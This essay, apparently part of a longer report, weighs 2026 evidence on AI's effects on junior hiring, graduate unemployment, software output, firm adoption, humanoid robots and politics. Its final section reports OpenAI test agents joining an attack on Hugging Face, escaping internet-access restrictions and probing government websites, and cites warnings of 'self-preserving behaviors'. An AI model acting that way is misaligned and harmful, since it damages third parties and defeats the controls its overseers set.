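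Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no mass displacement. Average employment at the firms in their payroll sample rose by about 6 per cent, and by about 4 per cent even in the occupations most exposed to AI. If AI were already transforming work on the scale of the industrial revolution, the change should be visible in a sample this large. But someone who looked at British wages in 1790 might have missed the industrial revolution too, so the result is much weaker evidence about 2036 than about 2026.

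The three economists say they have not shown that AI caused the gap. It is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. It also shrinks from about −0.18 to −0.09 in their main sample when they account for the education each occupation requires, according to Search Engine Journal's *The Junior Hiring Gap Your 2027 Marketing Budget Should Name*. The smaller gap could mean that something else has hurt jobs for graduates. But AI could also be hurting those jobs in particular, because language models are best at the kind of knowledge that people write down and teach in courses.

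### The remote-work explanation

During the pandemic, working from home spread through much the same jobs that language models affect. Software developers rank near the top in exposure to both, and electricians near the bottom. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the two rankings and argues that studies of AI have mistaken the effects of remote work for those of AI. New employees learn more slowly and are harder to supervise when they work remotely, so employers who allow remote work have a reason to prefer experienced people.

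A little algebra shows how the mistake could arise. Let G be a job's exposure to AI and W its exposure to remote work, measured on the same scale, and suppose they change the share of new hires who are junior by

y = aG + bW

An economist who leaves out remote work (W) will estimate the effect of AI as roughly a + 0.77b, where a is AI's actual effect and b is the effect of remote work. If AI has no effect and remote work lowers the junior share by 5 percentage points, AI will seem to lower it by about 3.9 points.

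Lambert and Schindler analysed 243 million hires and 407 million job adverts from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they looked at AI and remote work separately, a large increase in exposure to either one predicted a fall of around 5 points in the junior share. When they estimated both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

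The timing lends this explanation some support. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says junior hiring started to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release. Joshua Mask, an economist at Temple University, found lower earnings among new workers in jobs suited to remote work but no consistent harm in jobs exposed to AI (Temple University, 2026).

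Brynjolfsson and colleagues reasonably answer that the gap remained after they accounted for remote work, partly with data that Lambert and Schindler gave them. The gap kept widening into mid-2026, long after the pandemic. Young people's employment fell mainly in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where people use it more as an assistant. Remote work alone doesn't predict that difference. Lambert and Schindler, whose data stop in 2025, don't rule out large effects of AI on other parts of the labour market. Remote work may well have started the decline, and AI may now be adding to it.

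### The summer of 2026

If AI is closing off entry-level jobs, new graduates should be having trouble finding work. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for this in the Current Population Survey, the household survey used to calculate the official American unemployment rate. For people aged 22 to 25 whose highest qualification was a bachelor's degree, they compared June, July and August 2026 with the same months of the previous four years. Comparing the same months matters because graduates' unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year.

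Fairlie and Wu found no spike in young graduates' unemployment, which didn't rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or of young people without degrees. The official rate leaves out people who want a job but haven't looked for one recently. Including them added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but it still showed no significant increase in 2026. Fairlie and Wu did find some sign that unemployment was higher where jobs could be done remotely.

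This result and the Stanford one can both be right. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now manages a café counts as employed, so the loss of junior programming jobs needn't raise unemployment. A household survey also includes far fewer young graduates than a payroll company's records, so it could miss a small increase in unemployment.

Evidence from Canada is harder to fit with the Stanford result. Statistics Canada compared hiring in the six months before ChatGPT's release with the six months before August 2026. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that the hiring rate for workers aged 15 to 29 fell from 4 to 3.3 per cent in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2 to 3 per cent in the jobs AI could most easily replace. If AI were the main cause, hiring should have fallen more in the second group. Tahsin Mehdi,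 who co-wrote the study, says that tariffs and immigration make the effect of AI hard to isolate.

AI may have made it harder for some young Americans to start a career, but economists haven't established this. If it has, the effect is consistent with both camps' views, because it arrived without an agreed milestone and was still confined to one age group in certain jobs after three and a half years.

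### Nearly three times the code

AI's effect on how people work is easier to establish than its effect on employment. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They combined records of each developer's output with records of when the developer used AI, and compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similar developers who had not.

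Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of *commits*, the batches of changes that programmers save to a project, by 40 per cent. The cumulative increase reached 140 per cent with agents that work alongside a programmer, and 180 per cent with agents that work by themselves. Releases of finished software rose by only about 30 per cent.

Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by a weak link. Software needs people as well as code, for instance to decide what to build and to check that it works, and extra code is a poor substitute for their effort. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when one input can't replace another at all. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25. As an illustration, give AI's contribution A and human effort H equal weight, so that output is

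Y = (½A<sup>−3</sup> + ½H<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>

where the exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. Both inputs start at 1. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, Y rises by 24 per cent. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26 per cent. The equal weights are an assumption, but the answer is close to the 30 per cent that Demirer and colleagues measured.

They found the same pattern in four app marketplaces, where developers published somewhat more new apps but people didn't spend more time using apps overall. The time people spend using apps is a third bottleneck, after writing the code and releasing it, and no coding tool can remove it.

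This is the best evidence for slow diffusion because it shows that most of the gain disappeared before it reached customers, even though developers had already adopted the tools. It also suggests that diffusion could speed up if AI became able to do the checking and deciding as well. Human work on those steps would then no longer limit output, and the past rate of progress would be a poor guide to the future.

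### Big customers and small firms

Businesses as a whole appear to be adopting AI much more slowly than Anthropic's accounts suggest. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to Census Bureau figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in August 2026. The bureau has changed its question over the years, and a broader question can raise the share even if no more firms use AI, but the wording was the same for both figures. If the share kept rising at that rate, half of firms would be using AI in a little under five years.

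The number of Anthropic customers spending at least $100,000 a year, meanwhile, rose from about 950 to more than 11,900 in the twelve months to September 2026. These customers include more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. The two trends are compatible because the Census figure counts a two-person plumbing business and a bank as one firm each, so spending on AI can grow quickly while the number of firms using it grows slowly. Five customers account for a quarter of Anthropic's revenue.

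Large companies have not clearly profited from AI yet either. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on earnings was flat at 37 per cent. These figures rely on what managers report, and a firm may pass its savings on to customers rather than keep them as profit. Still, as in the GitHub result, the use of AI has grown a lot while final results have changed much less.

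### Counting humanoids

The number of humanoids that manufacturers ship is the closest thing to a count of general-purpose robots. Companies usually choose a humanoid body because they hope the robot will do many jobs, though it may do only one. Nobody knows exactly how many humanoids they shipped in the first half of 2026. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) collects three estimates, and *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports a fourth.

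| Who counted | Whose robots | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | The whole world's | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | The whole world's | Over 22,000 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | Chinese makers' only | Over 30,000 |
| Committee of 100 | China's only | Over 40,000 |

The two highest figures come from Chinese industry bodies, which have an interest in reporting large numbers and may also count different machines. Still, Chinese companies clearly dominate, with more than 97 per cent of shipments according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026).

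Counterpoint later put humanoid robot shipments for the first nine months at over 38,000, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Counterpoint attributed most of the growth to shops, amusement parks and public transport. One Chinese chain of parks expects to have about 1,000 robots from the market leader, AGIBOT, by the end of the year. Unitree, in second place, sells mainly for education and research. Galbot's robots have moved from a pharmacy trial to daily operation, but most humanoids in factories and warehouses are still on trial.

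There are far fewer figures on the paid work these robots do than on shipments. The Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô reports in *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng* that industrial and commercial buyers took more than 70 per cent of shipments in the first half of the year, up from about 50 per cent a year earlier, but that fairly few robots were doing economically valuable work. A robot that greets visitors at a theme park may well bring in enough money to cover its cost, but partly because people come to see a robot.

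Revenue and hours of use still allow a rough comparison with language AI. At $30,000 each, the price Binder used in his calculation, 38,000 humanoids would bring in about $1.1 billion. Anthropic alone took in about $33 billion over the same nine months. Running day and night, this year's humanoids and the 16,000 or so made in 2025 could work at most 9 million hours a week. If each of ChatGPT's weekly users spent five minutes a week with it, that would total 100 million hours. An hour of chat isn't equivalent to an hour of work, but the robot total is also too high, because most of them don't work through the night.

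Humanoids are therefore nowhere near the high bar and have barely reached the low one. Robot taxis have gone further, but they are much less general. Humanoid shipments are nearly four times what they were a year earlier, according to Counterpoint. Smart Analytics Global expects about 60,000 shipments in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030, which would be growth of about 70 per cent a year, much slower than today's. For now, almost all of AI's measurable effects come from software.

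### Politics without a ruling on AGI

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Based on METR's investigation, this is a clear case of software without a body causing real harm.

OpenAI afterwards paused its own work twice. In August it said it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September it announced a much wider pause covering its most capable models. Press Trust of India linked the September pause to an agent that had got round restrictions on internet access, and the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites. The agents' unauthorized activity was reason enough to pause, so OpenAI didn't have to decide whether they were generally intelligent.

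That same month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for the industry to slow down. The company's prospectus doesn't go that far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as a commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but not to slow down unless its competitors do too. The prospectus also warns investors that Anthropic's models could show "self-preserving behaviors", according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*.

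New laws have both added and delayed restrictions on AI. The European Union's omnibus law on AI, in force since July, bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026 but postpones the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review. New York's RAISE Act, which regulates the developers of the most advanced models, takes effect in January 2027.

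These responses meet the low standard for political effects, but only some of them concern what AI has done. The European ban covers images that people already make, and OpenAI's pauses followed things its agents had done, while Amodei's appeal is largely about what later models might do. When a government or company acts on a forecast, it shows that people take AI seriously, but not that AI has changed their lives. Such a response only partly supports the view that impact comes before recognition, because Yudkowsky worried that people would wait for an alarm, and some have acted without one.

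Robots have had political effects too. An ninh Thủ đô reports that at the end of July the United States banned imports of some Chinese humanoid and four-legged robots on grounds of national security and cybersecurity. The ban came before most of these robots had done much useful work.
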